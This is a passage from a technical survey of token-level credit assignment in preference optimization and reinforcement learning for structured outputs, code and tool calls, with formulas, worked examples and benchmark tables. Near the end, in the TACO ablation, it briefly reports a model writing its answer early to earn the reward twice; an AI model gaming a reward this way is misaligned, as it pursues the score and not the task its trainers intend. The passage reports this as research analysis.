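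where $|G|$ is the number of positions in $G$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. That term is SFT restricted to uncertain tokens, and it disappears when $G$ is empty.

Take the weather pair with starting probabilities of 0.40 for " France", 0.35 for " Texas" and 0.25 for " Ontario", and suppose the model is sure of every other token in the correct call. The paper's standard settings are $\beta = 0.5$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.87$. At the first step, the two terms push on the logits as follows:

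| | DPO term | Restoring term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| " France" | +0.25 | +0.30 | +0.55 |
| " Texas" | −0.25 | −0.175 | −0.425 |
| " Ontario" | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

The restoring term provides more than half of the push towards the correct city. It also raises the probability of uncertain tokens before the first divergence, such as `get_weather`, where DPO's own terms cancel.

The restoring term discourages likelihood erosion but does not rule it out. If training moved the three probabilities to 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54, the total loss would still fall, from 1.15 to 0.96. It would fall much further, to 0.50, if " France" rose to 0.72 and " Ontario" dropped to 0.18.

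### Results on PV-Miner and SciERC

The first version of the paper gives average results over five runs on PV-Miner. The table shows how many F1 points TAB-PO gained over SFT alone.

| Model | Broad labels | Finer labels | Spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +6.12 | +8.31 | +1.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +6.52 | +7.26 | +2.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.40 | +6.17 | +1.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.75 | +3.10 | −0.65 |

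The gains are largest for the finer labels, where SFT left the most mistakes, and they are smaller for larger models. The reported spread between runs is hard to trust, though, because the standard deviation for SFT on the 3-billion-parameter model is 0.00 for the broad labels and 19.25 for the spans.

The later version adds SciERC and tests six models. Every model improved by at least 4 points on relations and 6 on linked mentions. The average over SciERC's four measures rose by 12.0 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 4.9 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

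Fodeh and colleagues also compared TAB-PO with six other preference losses, including DPO, DPO-Positive, TDPO and TI-DPO. Across six models and seven measures, TAB-PO beat the best of the other losses in 39 of 42 comparisons. It lost only on spans, where the lenient scoring accepts any quotation that contains the correct passage.

TDPO and TI-DPO, the two competing methods with token-level losses, showed no consistent advantage over plain DPO. TDPO beat it in about a third of the comparisons and TI-DPO in about half. A token-level loss is evidently not enough to improve structured output. TDPO's extra term limits drift from the reference model, and TI-DPO relies on estimates of which tokens matter, while TAB-PO directly pushes up the probability of any correct token when that probability is low.

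TAB-PO's lead over the other methods is harder to interpret. The paper doesn't seem to state whether those methods were trained on the same preference pairs, so some of the lead could come from the choice of rejected outputs.

### How much comes from the pairs?

Each ablation varies one part of TAB-PO, using Llama-3.2-3B. The figures below are changes in F1, averaged over the measures for each task. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's scores.

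| Change to the standard setup | PV-Miner | SciERC |
|---|---|---|
| Three rejected outputs per input instead of one | +3.12 | +0.55 |
| Rejected outputs from experts instead of the model's confusions | −0.75 | −1.26 |
| Restoring threshold $\tau$ of 0.25 instead of 0.87 | −18.30 | −4.29 |
| Restoring strength $\lambda$ of 0.1 instead of 0.5 | −0.94 | −1.09 |
| Restoring strength $\lambda$ of 2 instead of 0.5 | +1.71 | +0.03 |
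| Extra weight on tokens in labels, spans and links | +0.76 | +0.42 |

Drawing rejected outputs from the model's own confusions raised the score by about one point. Lowering the threshold had a much larger effect, and it was harmful. With $\tau = 0.25$, the score for PV-Miner's finer labels fell to 48.6, about 20 points below what the first version reports for the same model after SFT alone. With a threshold that low, the term takes effect too late. The probability of " France" could drop from 0.40 to 0.26 without triggering it, and by then the model would be writing another city.

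Training on three rejected outputs per input raised the PV-Miner score by three points, but it's unclear whether the additional mistakes caused the gain. Each input's correct output also appears in three pairs, so the model may have trained on it more.

The ablations lack two runs. One would keep the restoring term and drop the preference loss, which would show whether rejected outputs add anything to further SFT on uncertain tokens. The other would drop the restoring term, and the DPO baseline could serve as this run only if it used the same pairs and settings. Fodeh and colleagues conclude that the ablations rule out an explanation based on data alone, but the ablations don't rule out one based mostly on SFT.

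The last row of the table is the most relevant to token-weighted objectives because only the weights change. Labels, spans and links make up at most a fifth of the output, which left plenty of other text to discount. Yet the weights added less than a point on average, and 1.5 points on the finer labels. In the first version, they added 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over five runs. That version gave zero weight to all other tokens, including the comma that should come before a missing record.

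The first version also varied the size of the edits. Rejected outputs that differed from the chosen ones in 15.8% of the tokens raised the average F1 by 1.2 points, while those that differed in 7.7% raised it by only 0.2. This suggests that the smallest edits don't make the best training data, even though smaller edits locate a mistake more precisely.

### Focused-DPO: finding where programs go wrong

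A program has no fields for a parser to compare, so a method has to find the decisive passage in some other way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focused-DPO*, compare programs that the model wrote for the same problem:

1. The model writes ten programs and a set of tests.
2. A ranking similar to Google's PageRank gives programs credit for passing trusted tests, and tests credit when trusted programs pass them.
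3. The tests that the top program passes become the standard, and each of the other programs counts as right or wrong by that standard.
4. For a right and a wrong program, the method strips away the text they share at the beginning and end. The part left in the middle is the "error-prone point".
5. It selects pairs with a large difference in rank and long stretches of shared text.

This gave 5,000 training pairs per model. To check that the middles matter, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct continue from the shared beginning plus one of the two middles. The programs passed 90.0% of the time after the right middle and 3.2% of the time after the wrong one. Some of this gap is built in because the method selects middles that separate right programs from wrong ones, but the 3.2% pass rate still shows that the model almost never recovers from the mistake. Before training, the model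 also showed little preference between the two middles. TTPA looks for such near-ties in function calls, while Focused-DPO finds them by testing complete programs.

The loss doubles the weight of the middle and drops the ending of the rejected program. With $u_w$ and $u_l$ for the two middles and $e_w$ for the ending of the chosen program, the margin becomes

$$m_F = 2\,\big[h_\theta(u_w) - h_\theta(u_l)\big] + h_\theta(e_w)$$

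where each $h_\theta$ covers only that part of the program, given the text before it. The terms for the shared beginning cancel, as in DPO.

In the weather pair, the middles are " France" and " Texas". Focused-DPO would double the weight on both. It would raise the probability of `"days": 3` after " France" but no longer lower it after " Texas". It would handle an omission less well. If the rejected call leaves out `days`, its middle is empty and its closing braces count as part of the shared ending, so the loss would raise the probability of the missing argument without directly penalizing the brace that came too early.

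Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on five models. The table gives pass rates on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | TDPO | Focused-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 31.2% | 29.5% | 31.0% | 32.5% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct | 18.1% | 18.3% | 18.4% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 19.3% | 20.1% | 19.8% | 20.9% | 21.3% |
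| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, base | 24.1% | 25.1% | 24.4% | 25.3% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, base | 15.5% | 16.6% | 16.1% | 16.4% | 16.9% |

On all five models, Focused-DPO beat DPO by 0.8 to 2.9 points and TDPO by 0.4 to 1.4 points. TDPO also beat DPO on all five, although it did poorly on PV-Miner and SciERC. One possible reason is that many different programs can solve the same problem, so TDPO's loss, which limits drift from the reference model and preserves variety, does less harm in code generation than in a task with one right label.

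Further experiments on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct separate the effects of the two changes to the loss. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, each in its original form and in a version with stricter tests. The average pass rate over the four versions was 84.0% for DPO and 85.3% for Focused-DPO. Dropping the rejected ending without doubling the weight of the middle gave 84.7%, about half of the gain. Each change adds only a few solved problems, so a repeat with another random seed could change how much of the gain comes from each.

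Raising the weight on the middle from 2 to 5 lowered the average to 79.3%, below the 82.5% the model scored before training.

### Target-DPO: penalizing only the changed lines

*IterPref* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a method later renamed Target-DPO, obtains its preference pairs from debugging. GPT-4o writes a programming task, a solution and tests. If the solution fails, a language model tries to repair it for up to five rounds. The first version to pass becomes the chosen program, and a randomly selected earlier version becomes the rejected one. In one example, the rejected program computes a sample variance by dividing by the number of values instead of that number minus one.

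A text comparison then finds the lines that differ. The method discards pairs that differ only trivially, such as in comments or variable names, leaving 59,302 pairs. The loss includes every token of the chosen program but only the tokens on changed lines of the rejected program.

The next table compares the resulting pushes on the weather pair, assuming each argument is on its own line. Each figure is a weight, except for the function name, where it is the difference between the weights in the two calls.

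| Token | DPO | Focused-DPO | Target-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_weather`, in both calls | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| " France" | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| " Texas" | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| `3` after " France" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| `3` after " Texas" | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Target-DPO thus applies a full SFT-like update to the shared text, while Focused-DPO leaves the beginning alone. Models usually write a function call on a single line, so a line-by-line comparison would count the whole call as changed and the mask would exclude nothing. A version for function calls would have to compare fields or tokens instead.

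Wu and colleagues trained several models on the same pairs with different losses. The scores below are averages over the same four sets of Python problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the three preference losses also include an ordinary SFT term.

| Training | CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 63.6% |
| DPO on whole programs | 75.5% | 63.1% |
| SFT on the chosen programs | 80.8% | 80.4% |
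| Penalty on the changed lines and their neighbours | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| Target-DPO | 82.2% | 81.9% |

Target-DPO beat whole-program DPO by 6.7 points on the first model and 18.8 on the second. Both methods used the same pairs, so the mask must explain the difference unless other settings also differed. But SFT on the chosen programs alone gained 3.1 and 16.8 points, compared with 4.5 and 18.3 for Target-DPO, so the rejected programs added about 1.5 points on each model.

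The mask therefore seems to help mainly by avoiding the harm of penalizing code outside the mistake. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, penalizing whole rejected programs eliminated the benefit of learning from the chosen ones, even with an SFT term in the loss. Penalizing one or two extra lines on each side of the mistake also lowered the scores.

Plain DPO may look worse here than it would with gentler training. For Target-DPO, Wu and colleagues report updating all the weights of models this size at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. If the plain DPO runs used the same rate, it could have amplified the harm from penalizing correct code.

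SFT helped much less in the Focused-DPO experiments and even lowered one model's LiveCodeBench score. One likely reason is that Focused-DPO takes its chosen programs from the model in training, which has little to learn from copying itself, whereas Target-DPO's chosen programs originate with GPT-4o. If a developer has reference calls from a stronger model, SFT should therefore provide much of the improvement before any preference training.

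Wu and colleagues also tried masking both programs in each pair, so that only the changed lines of the chosen program counted. The model lost its basic ability to write code and couldn't complete the benchmarks. Pairs cut at the first divergence could cause the same problem, because they also don't reinforce the rest of the correct output.

### Testing each part of a program

Focused-DPO and Target-DPO infer the location of a mistake by comparing two programs. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a program's functions separately. These functions are subroutines, not calls to outside tools.

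A large coding model first splits a known solution into subroutines and writes tests for each. The model being trained receives the outline and fills in the code. The method then inserts that model's subroutines into the correct program one at a time and runs the tests, so each subroutine gets a label in addition to the label for the whole program.

Training uses Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single outputs marked good or bad instead of pairs. For subroutine $i$, let $r_i$ be the change since the start of training in the log-probability of its tokens, and let $z$ be a baseline that measures how far the model has drifted overall. The loss is

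$$\ell_i = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma(\beta(r_i - z)) & \text{if the subroutine passes its tests} \\ 1 - \sigma(\beta(z - r_i)) & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

The full method, STEP-KTODER, adds the average of these losses to an ordinary KTO loss for the whole program. When a failing program contains a correct subroutine, the subroutine's own label therefore pushes its probability up while the program's label pushes it down.

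The table gives pass rates on the hard part of BigCodeBench, whose tasks draw on many software libraries, followed by those on LiveCodeBench.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% / 5.2% | 10.1% / 10.0% | 10.8% / 12.7% |
| DPO | 5.4% / 5.6% | 11.5% / 11.2% | 11.5% / 12.7% |
| Target-DPO | 6.8% / 1.9% | 10.8% / 11.2% | 10.8% / 11.2% |
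| KTO | 6.1% / 5.2% | 11.5% / 11.6% | 12.2% / 12.7% |
| STEP-KTODER | 6.8% / 5.6% | 12.8% / 12.7% | 12.8% / 13.1% |

Across all seven benchmarks and three models, Target-DPO scored below plain DPO in 11 cases, above it in 4 and level with it in 6. Target-DPO trained on its original 59,000 pairs, while DPO trained on passing and failing programs that each model had written itself. Nechnech and colleagues also trained small add-on weights at one twentieth of the original learning rate. Their result is a good reason to doubt that the large gains Wu and colleagues reported for Target-DPO carry over to every setup but, given these differences, it isn't evidence that masking is worse than penalizing whole programs.

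Comparing STEP-KTODER with KTO is fairer because both used the same programs and whole-program labels. Over three runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, subroutine labels raised the average from 11.3% to 12.8% on BigCodeBench's hard part and from 10.9% to 12.3% on LiveCodeBench. The other five benchmarks barely changed. The improvement is consistent but small, about two more tasks out of 148 on the hard part of BigCodeBench.

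Most of this gain came from programs whose labels conflicted with those of their subroutines. Some passed the official tests even though one of their subroutines failed its own tests, usually because the official tests had missed a case. When Nechnech and colleagues ignored such conflicts, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 11.5% and 11.9% on the two hard benchmarks, almost the same as KTO. The remaining labels still identified the faulty subroutines in failing programs, so locating the fault within a wrong output added very little in this experiment.

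That matters for function calls because the useful conflicts can't arise within a single call if the answer key is complete. One wrong argument makes the whole call wrong. They can arise over a series of calls, when the model recovers from an early mistake and still completes the task.

The subroutine labels located real faults. Replacing the failing subroutines with correct ones repaired 74.9% of the failing programs, while replacing the same number of passing ones repaired 1.2%. Labels from a language model were less reliable. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the tests on 94.1% of failing subroutines but only 52.2% of passing ones, and training on its labels lowered scores. An incomplete answer key for function calls would similarly mark acceptable values as wrong.

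Subroutine labels also couldn't replace the label on the whole output. Without that label, the 3-billion-parameter model's scores fell to 10.0% and 11.2%, below those of KTO.

### How function calls differ

Fodeh and colleagues name tool calling as a direction for future work because two outputs may differ in only one tool argument. However, TAB-PO's way of choosing mistakes depends on a fixed list of labels. A model that confuses two PV-Miner labels on held-out messages will probably confuse them again. In function calling, the functions and values change with every application, so knowing that a model confuses " France" with " Texas" helps only with requests about Paris. Broader habits, such as omitting a required argument or filling in an optional one, are more likely to recur.

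The scores also measure different things. F1 gives credit for each correct record, and SciERC's score for terms checks only which *types* of term the model found in a text. A function call has to be right as a whole. If a model gets each of a call's three arguments right 90% of the time, independently of the others, 73% of its calls are correct. Raising that 90% to 92% would make 78% of them correct. A small gain in F1 could therefore mean a larger gain in correct calls, but only if the remaining errors don't cluster in the same calls.

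Masks and weights should matter less for function calls than for the other outputs, because function calls are usually short and dilution grows with the amount of text after the mistake. PV-Miner's outputs have up to 1,140 tokens, SciERC's have up to 3,112, and a program can contain long stretches of correct code around one mistake.

Finally, unlike a coding model, which always has to write a program, a function-calling model sometimes shouldn't make a call. Target-DPO and the restoring term in TAB-PO both directly raise the probability of the chosen output. If that output is always a call, these methods could make the model more likely to call a function when none fits, as happened with Pötzsch and colleagues' pairs. Adapting either method to function calls would require pairs in which the correct response is to ask a question or decline.

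## What does reinforcement learning with token-level credit show about tool calls?

The experiments on token-weighted DPO used chat, summaries and mathematics, but reinforcement learning experiments test the same idea on tool calls. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards for single outputs instead of from preference pairs. As with a preference label, training can spread the reward for a whole call evenly over its tokens or concentrate it on some of them.

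### How GRPO gives every token the same credit

Most of these experiments build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ outputs, and a program or another model gives each output a reward $r_i$. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

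Leaving out a limit on the step size and an optional penalty for drifting from the reference model, training then moves the model's weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $T_i$ is the length of output $i$. Every token in an output has the same advantage.

Suppose the model answers the weather request four times, naming France in three calls and Texas in one. With rewards of 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one, the correct calls each have an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. These advantages add up to zero, so the group acts on the call much as a DPO pair does. At the city, the pushes on the logits are +1.73 for " France", −1.73 for " Texas" and 0 for " Ontario". Findings about how to divide credit in GRPO should therefore partly carry over to DPO. In GRPO, however,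 the model keeps writing new outputs as it trains, so the group contains its current mistakes.

### How ResT scores and weights a call

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResT*, give some parts of a response more credit than others. They split conversations into single steps. At each step the model sees the conversation so far and writes its reasoning and then a call or a reply, which a program compares with a reference. A format score is 1 if all the required fields appear in the right order. The correctness score is

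$$S = \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{1 + n + v}$$

where $n$ is the number of calls in the reference and $v$ the number of argument values. The first term, $r_{\text{name}}$, is the number of function names that the output and the reference share, divided by the number that appear in either. The second adds up the same ratio for each call's parameter names, and the third counts values that match exactly. The Texas call scores $(1+1+1)/(1+1+2) = 0.75$.

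GRPO's standardization can distort this partial credit. If the other three calls in the group are perfect, the Texas call's advantage is −1.73, the same as if it had scored 0. If the other three all name a wrong function and score 0, its advantage is +1.73, and training makes " Texas" more likely. *MATCH* (2026) points out that when a reward adds up separate parts, arguments attached to the wrong function can also earn points. Its own reward counts the arguments only if the function name is right.

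ResT sorts the tokens of a response into four regions: format tags, function names, parameters and reasoning. Each region has a weight that multiplies the advantage. The starting weight depends on the region's average entropy $H$, which measures how undecided the model is about the next token:

$$w \propto \frac{1}{1 - e^{-H}}$$

This gives more weight to tokens that the model is already sure of, although Lin and colleagues object in their conference slides that equal weights waste training on such tokens. If ResT applied the rule to single tokens, a brace with a probability of 0.99 would have about 12 times the weight of a city for which the model gave " France", " Texas" and " Ontario" probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Averaging over regions softens the effect, but it also gives " Texas" and the `3` after it the same weight, so ResT can't single out the wrong argument.

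During training, the weights change with the progress $\nu$, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$w_{\text{format}}(\nu) = \max(w_{\min},\, w_{\text{format}} - \alpha_f \nu), \qquad w_{\text{param}}(\nu) = \min(w_{\max},\, w_{\text{param}} + \alpha_p \nu)$$

The constants $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_p$ set the speed of the change. The weight on reasoning rises in the same way as the weight on parameters, and function names always have the maximum weight. ResT then divides all the weights by their average over the response.

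That division can undo part of the schedule. Suppose a response has 250 tokens of reasoning, 30 of parameters, 10 of function names and 10 of format tags, and their respective weights start at 0.5, 1, 2 and 2 and end at 1, 1.5, 2 and 1. The schedule raises the weight on parameters, but after the division that weight falls from 1.54 to 1.38, while the weight on reasoning rises from 0.77 to 0.92. When reasoning makes up most of a response, the schedule mainly moves credit from the call to the reasoning.

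### Does reweighting keep the gradient unbiased?

Lin and colleagues justify their weights as a way to reduce noise in the gradient, which varies depending on the few outputs sampled to compute it. They derive the weights that minimize an upper bound on this variance. They also state that reweighting keeps the estimate unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples would still equal the true gradient. But their proof covers only equal weights, for which the average has the same direction as the true gradient and differs from it only by a constant factor.

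Unequal token weights generally change the direction of the average gradient estimate. If $g_t$ is the average contribution of the token at position $t$ to the true gradient, and $w_t$ is that token's weight, reweighting replaces $\sum_t g_t$ with $\sum_t w_t g_t$. For example, raising one of the model's parameters might improve the expected reward at a rate of 1.0 through the reasoning and reduce it at a rate of 0.6 through the arguments. The true derivative is +0.4, so training should raise that parameter. With token weights of 0.5 on the reasoning and 1.5 on the arguments, the estimate averages $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$, and training lowers the parameter instead.

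This bias may be tolerable. If each decision depended on separate model parameters, positive token weights would only make the model learn some decisions faster than others. Some bias can also be acceptable in exchange for a less noisy estimate. But low variance is a poor guide to which tokens to emphasize in training, because a token contributes little variance when the model has little left to learn there.

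### Results on BFCL

Lin and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on 4,000 examples. They tested GRPO, ResT, and SFT that put extra weight on either the call or the reasoning. The table gives accuracy on BFCL's 800 multi-turn tasks.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.62% | 48.00% | 33.00% | 36.62% |
| SFT | 14.25% | 43.00% | 28.75% | 28.12% |
| SFT, extra weight on call tokens | 13.50% | 48.25% | 29.00% | 27.62% |
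| SFT, extra weight on reasoning tokens | 15.00% | 41.25% | 25.12% | 27.00% |
| GRPO | 14.50% | 41.62% | 36.00% | 38.88% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 14.88% | 40.38% | 32.38% | 34.12% |
| ResT | 16.00% | 50.38% | 40.13% | 44.25% |

Compared with plain SFT, extra weight on call tokens raised the 4B model's score by 5.25 points and changed the others by less than a point. Plain SFT had lowered the 4B model's score by 5 points, so with the extra weight it got only two more tasks right than before training. On Llama-3.2-3B, the same weighting lowered accuracy on BFCL's single-turn calls from 65.4% with plain SFT to 57.1% on expert-written questions, and from 63.0% to 45.5% on user-contributed ones.

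ResT scored highest at every model size. The paper's headline gain of 8.76 points is ResT's lead over GRPO on the 4B model, where GRPO scored below the untrained model. ResT led GRPO by 1.5 points, or 12 tasks, on the 1.7B model and by 4.1 and 5.4 points on the two largest models. Compared with the untrained models, ResT gained 2.38 points at 4B and 7 to 8 points at the other sizes.

ResT's advantage over GRPO is much smaller on the single-turn tests, which are better suited to finding wrong tokens. Averaged over the four Qwen models, ResT beat GRPO by 0.6 points on expert-written calls and 0.4 on user-contributed ones, but was 0.6 points worse at declining unsuitable functions. Llama-3.2-3B was an exception, with ResT ahead by 8.8 points on expert-written calls and 4.7 on user-contributed ones. That model scored only 17.4% on the expert-written calls before training, so it may have gained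 more from learning the format than the Qwen models did.

ResT may help in long conversations by preserving the model's reasoning, which would explain why multi-turn scores improved much more than single-call scores. In the published training curves, GRPO's responses shrank to about 125 tokens while ResT's stayed above 300, although both methods ended with similar rewards.

In another experiment, on multilingual tool use, *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) multiplied the reward on argument-value tokens by 1.5 or 3. This improved results with GRPO but made training unstable with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method.

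### Do fixed weights help?

Lin and colleagues tested which parts of ResT matter by removing them one at a time and running the models on the 597 questions of API-Bank, another tool-use benchmark.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.65% | 65.33% | 66.50% |
| ResT with fixed weights | 61.14% | 67.84% | 65.83% |
| ResT without updates on reasoning | 62.98% | 64.49% | 66.33% |
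| ResT without reward scaling | 64.15% | 64.15% | 64.15% |
| Full ResT | 64.99% | 68.68% | 70.69% |

The full method beat fixed weights by 0.8 to 4.9 points, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence for the schedule. But fixed weights, which give names and parameters a constant bonus, had no overall benefit over GRPO's equal weights. Across the three models, GRPO answered 1,167 questions correctly and ResT with fixed weights answered 1,163.

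Training only on the call did slightly worse than GRPO at every size. When a model reasons first, it may choose the French city in its reasoning and then copy it into the call. The token that determines whether the call is correct is then in the reasoning, which call-only training leaves out.

The row on reward scaling is a reason to doubt the whole table. ResT multiplies every reward by $1 - \bar\nu$, where $\bar\nu$ is again the training progress. All the outputs in a group share this factor, so it cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. Removing the factor should change almost nothing, but the 8B model lost 6.5 points without it. Either the code differs from the published formula, or two runs of nearly the same recipe can differ by more than the gains in the table. The 8B model's lead over GRPO also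 comes entirely from the hardest 131 questions. The main API-Bank scores are each method's best after tuning, which favours ResT because it has more settings to tune.

### Weights from the reference call

ResT's regions can't distinguish a wrong city from a right number of days. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, use the reference answer to find the tokens that matter. Their method, MRTPO, works as follows for each reward:

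1. The model writes a response in the usual way, and a checker scores it.
2. The method computes the model's token probabilities for the same response twice more, once with the checker's information in the prompt (such as the reference call) and once without it.
3. It measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ at each position, which gives a relevance $q_t$ between 0 and 1.
4. It multiplies the advantage by $w_t = (1-\beta) + \beta\, q_t/\bar q$, where $\bar q$ is the average relevance and $\beta$ is the share of the credit that follows relevance.

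On the Texas call, a model given the French reference would change its prediction mainly at the city. Suppose the relevance is 0.8 at " Texas" and 0.02 at each of the 19 other tokens. With $\beta = 0.5$, " Texas" has a weight of about 7.3 and the others about 0.67, ignoring a cap that can apply when several rewards are concentrated on the same token. Nobody has to label the tokens, but each reward needs another pass through the model.

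The baseline is GDPO, a version of GRPO that standardizes each reward separately before adding them up. MRTPO differs from GDPO only in how it distributes credit across tokens, so this comparison is cleaner than TTPA's ablation, whose control the TTPA paper doesn't describe. The table gives BFCL accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Training | Expert-written calls | User-contributed calls |
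|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.0% ± 0.8 | 64.8% ± 0.6 |
| GDPO | 79.3% ± 1.7 | 67.1% ± 2.4 |
| MRTPO | 80.1% ± 1.0 | 68.7% ± 0.9 |

Moving the credit to the relevant tokens added 0.8 and 1.6 points, which is less than the spread between GDPO's runs. The evidence is stronger for SQL database queries, where a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 71.6% to 73.2% and neither method's standard deviation exceeded 0.3 points.

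### Separating the call from the final answer

In longer tasks, the reward often depends on the final answer. A model can make a bad call and still answer correctly, or make the right call and misread the result. GRPO gives the call and the answer the same advantage in both cases.

*SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one reward to score the calls and another to score the final reply. It standardizes each reward separately, then applies the call reward only to the calls and the reasoning around them, and the reply reward only to the reply. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this separation improved on GRPO with the same data, rewards and starting model by 1.36 points on BFCL's single-turn calls, 2.53 on held-out tasks from the training dataset, and 9.15 on τ²-Bench's simulated customer service. The small gain on single calls and the large one in conversations are similar to ResT's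 results. Zhan and colleagues describe the separation as introducing some bias in exchange for lower variance.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (November 2026) examines training without such a separation. Its models solve math problems by running Python code, so the tool calls are programs instead of JSON. In one GRPO run with Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy peaked at 39.0% and then fell to 26.6%. The share of conversations with a tool call stayed roughly stable, but the share of calls that ran successfully dropped from 69% in the first 200 steps to 48% in the next 300.

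The paper attributes part of this decline to the length of failed conversations. The model called the tool again in 89% of cases when its first call failed, compared with 12% when it succeeded. Conversations that end in a wrong answer therefore tend to contain more calls, and all of those calls receive negative credit, even retries that worked.

Here is a small example. The version of GRPO in the paper counts each conversation once per turn when it standardizes the rewards, which gives these advantages:

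| Final answer | Turns | All tokens | Tokens in calls | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 100 | 50 | +1.41 |
| Wrong | 4 | 400 | 120 | −0.71 |

If both conversations count equally, the average credit on calls is $(0.5 \times 1.41 - 0.3 \times 0.71)/2 \approx +0.25$. But many implementations average over all tokens, which gives the longer conversation four times the influence. The credit on calls is then $(50 \times 1.41 - 120 \times 0.71)/500 \approx -0.03$, so training on balance discourages the calls the model made.

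The paper made both calculations for 500 training batches from that run. In 368 of them, or 73.6%, the credit on calls was positive with equal weight per conversation and negative with equal weight per token. The opposite happened in five. Because both calculations use outputs from the same training run, they don't show that equal weight per conversation would have prevented the decline. Negative credit also doesn't necessarily reduce tool use, since the model may switch to a different and possibly worse call.

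DPO on whole conversations carries a similar risk, because the net credit on calls is negative whenever the rejected conversation has more call tokens.

The paper's remedy, transition-aware credit assignment (TACA), has three parts:

- If the average advantage over all call tokens in a group is negative, TACA raises each of them by the same amount until the average is zero.
- It compares the rewards of sampled conversations that used the tool with those that didn't. If tool use did better, it adds credit to the marker that opens a call and subtracts credit from the marker that opens a direct answer, and vice versa.
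- It stores calls from successful conversations and trains on their tokens with an SFT loss.

Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.6% with GRPO to 33.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 39.9% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Removing any one part of the method lowered the smaller model's average by 2.7 to 3.0 points. The paper doesn't test the SFT part alone, and it leaves variation between training runs to future work.

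### Measuring what a call contributed

TACA still judges a call by the final outcome. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, published in June, measure whether the call changed the answer. Their models answer questions about images and can write code that crops or enlarges part of the picture. During training, the method makes the model give a short answer just before the call and another after it has seen and considered the result. Each answer scores 1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The value of the call is the difference:

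$$\Delta = r(\text{answer after}) - r(\text{answer before})$$

This value also determines which tokens share in the credit or blame for the final answer:

| Before the call | After the call | Tokens that receive the final answer's credit or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | All |
| Right | Wrong | The code and the reasoning after it |
| Right | Right | The reasoning before the call |
| Wrong | Wrong | The reasoning before the call |

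An unnecessary call thus gets no credit when the answer is correct, and a reasonable attempt at a hard question is not directly penalized when the answer is wrong. A second loss term, based on $\Delta$ itself, applies to the whole response unless the call was harmful.

TACO averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, against 63.7% for the best rival agent of similar size, but the rivals' training data also differed. The ablation on five benchmarks is more informative. The full method scored 72.0%. Applying the final answer's credit to every token, instead of only to chosen tokens, lowered the score to 70.0%. Replacing the difference between the two answers' scores with their sum lowered it from 72.0% to 67.5%. Feng and colleagues attribute that drop to the model writing its answer early, which earned the reward twice.

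For a weather request, this method would reward looking up the forecast, because the model can't know it beforehand. It wouldn't detect a wrong argument that the model later corrected, because when a response contains several calls, TACO has the model give its second answer only after the last call. If the model looked up Paris, Texas, noticed the mistake and then looked up Paris, France, both calls would share the credit for the correct forecast.
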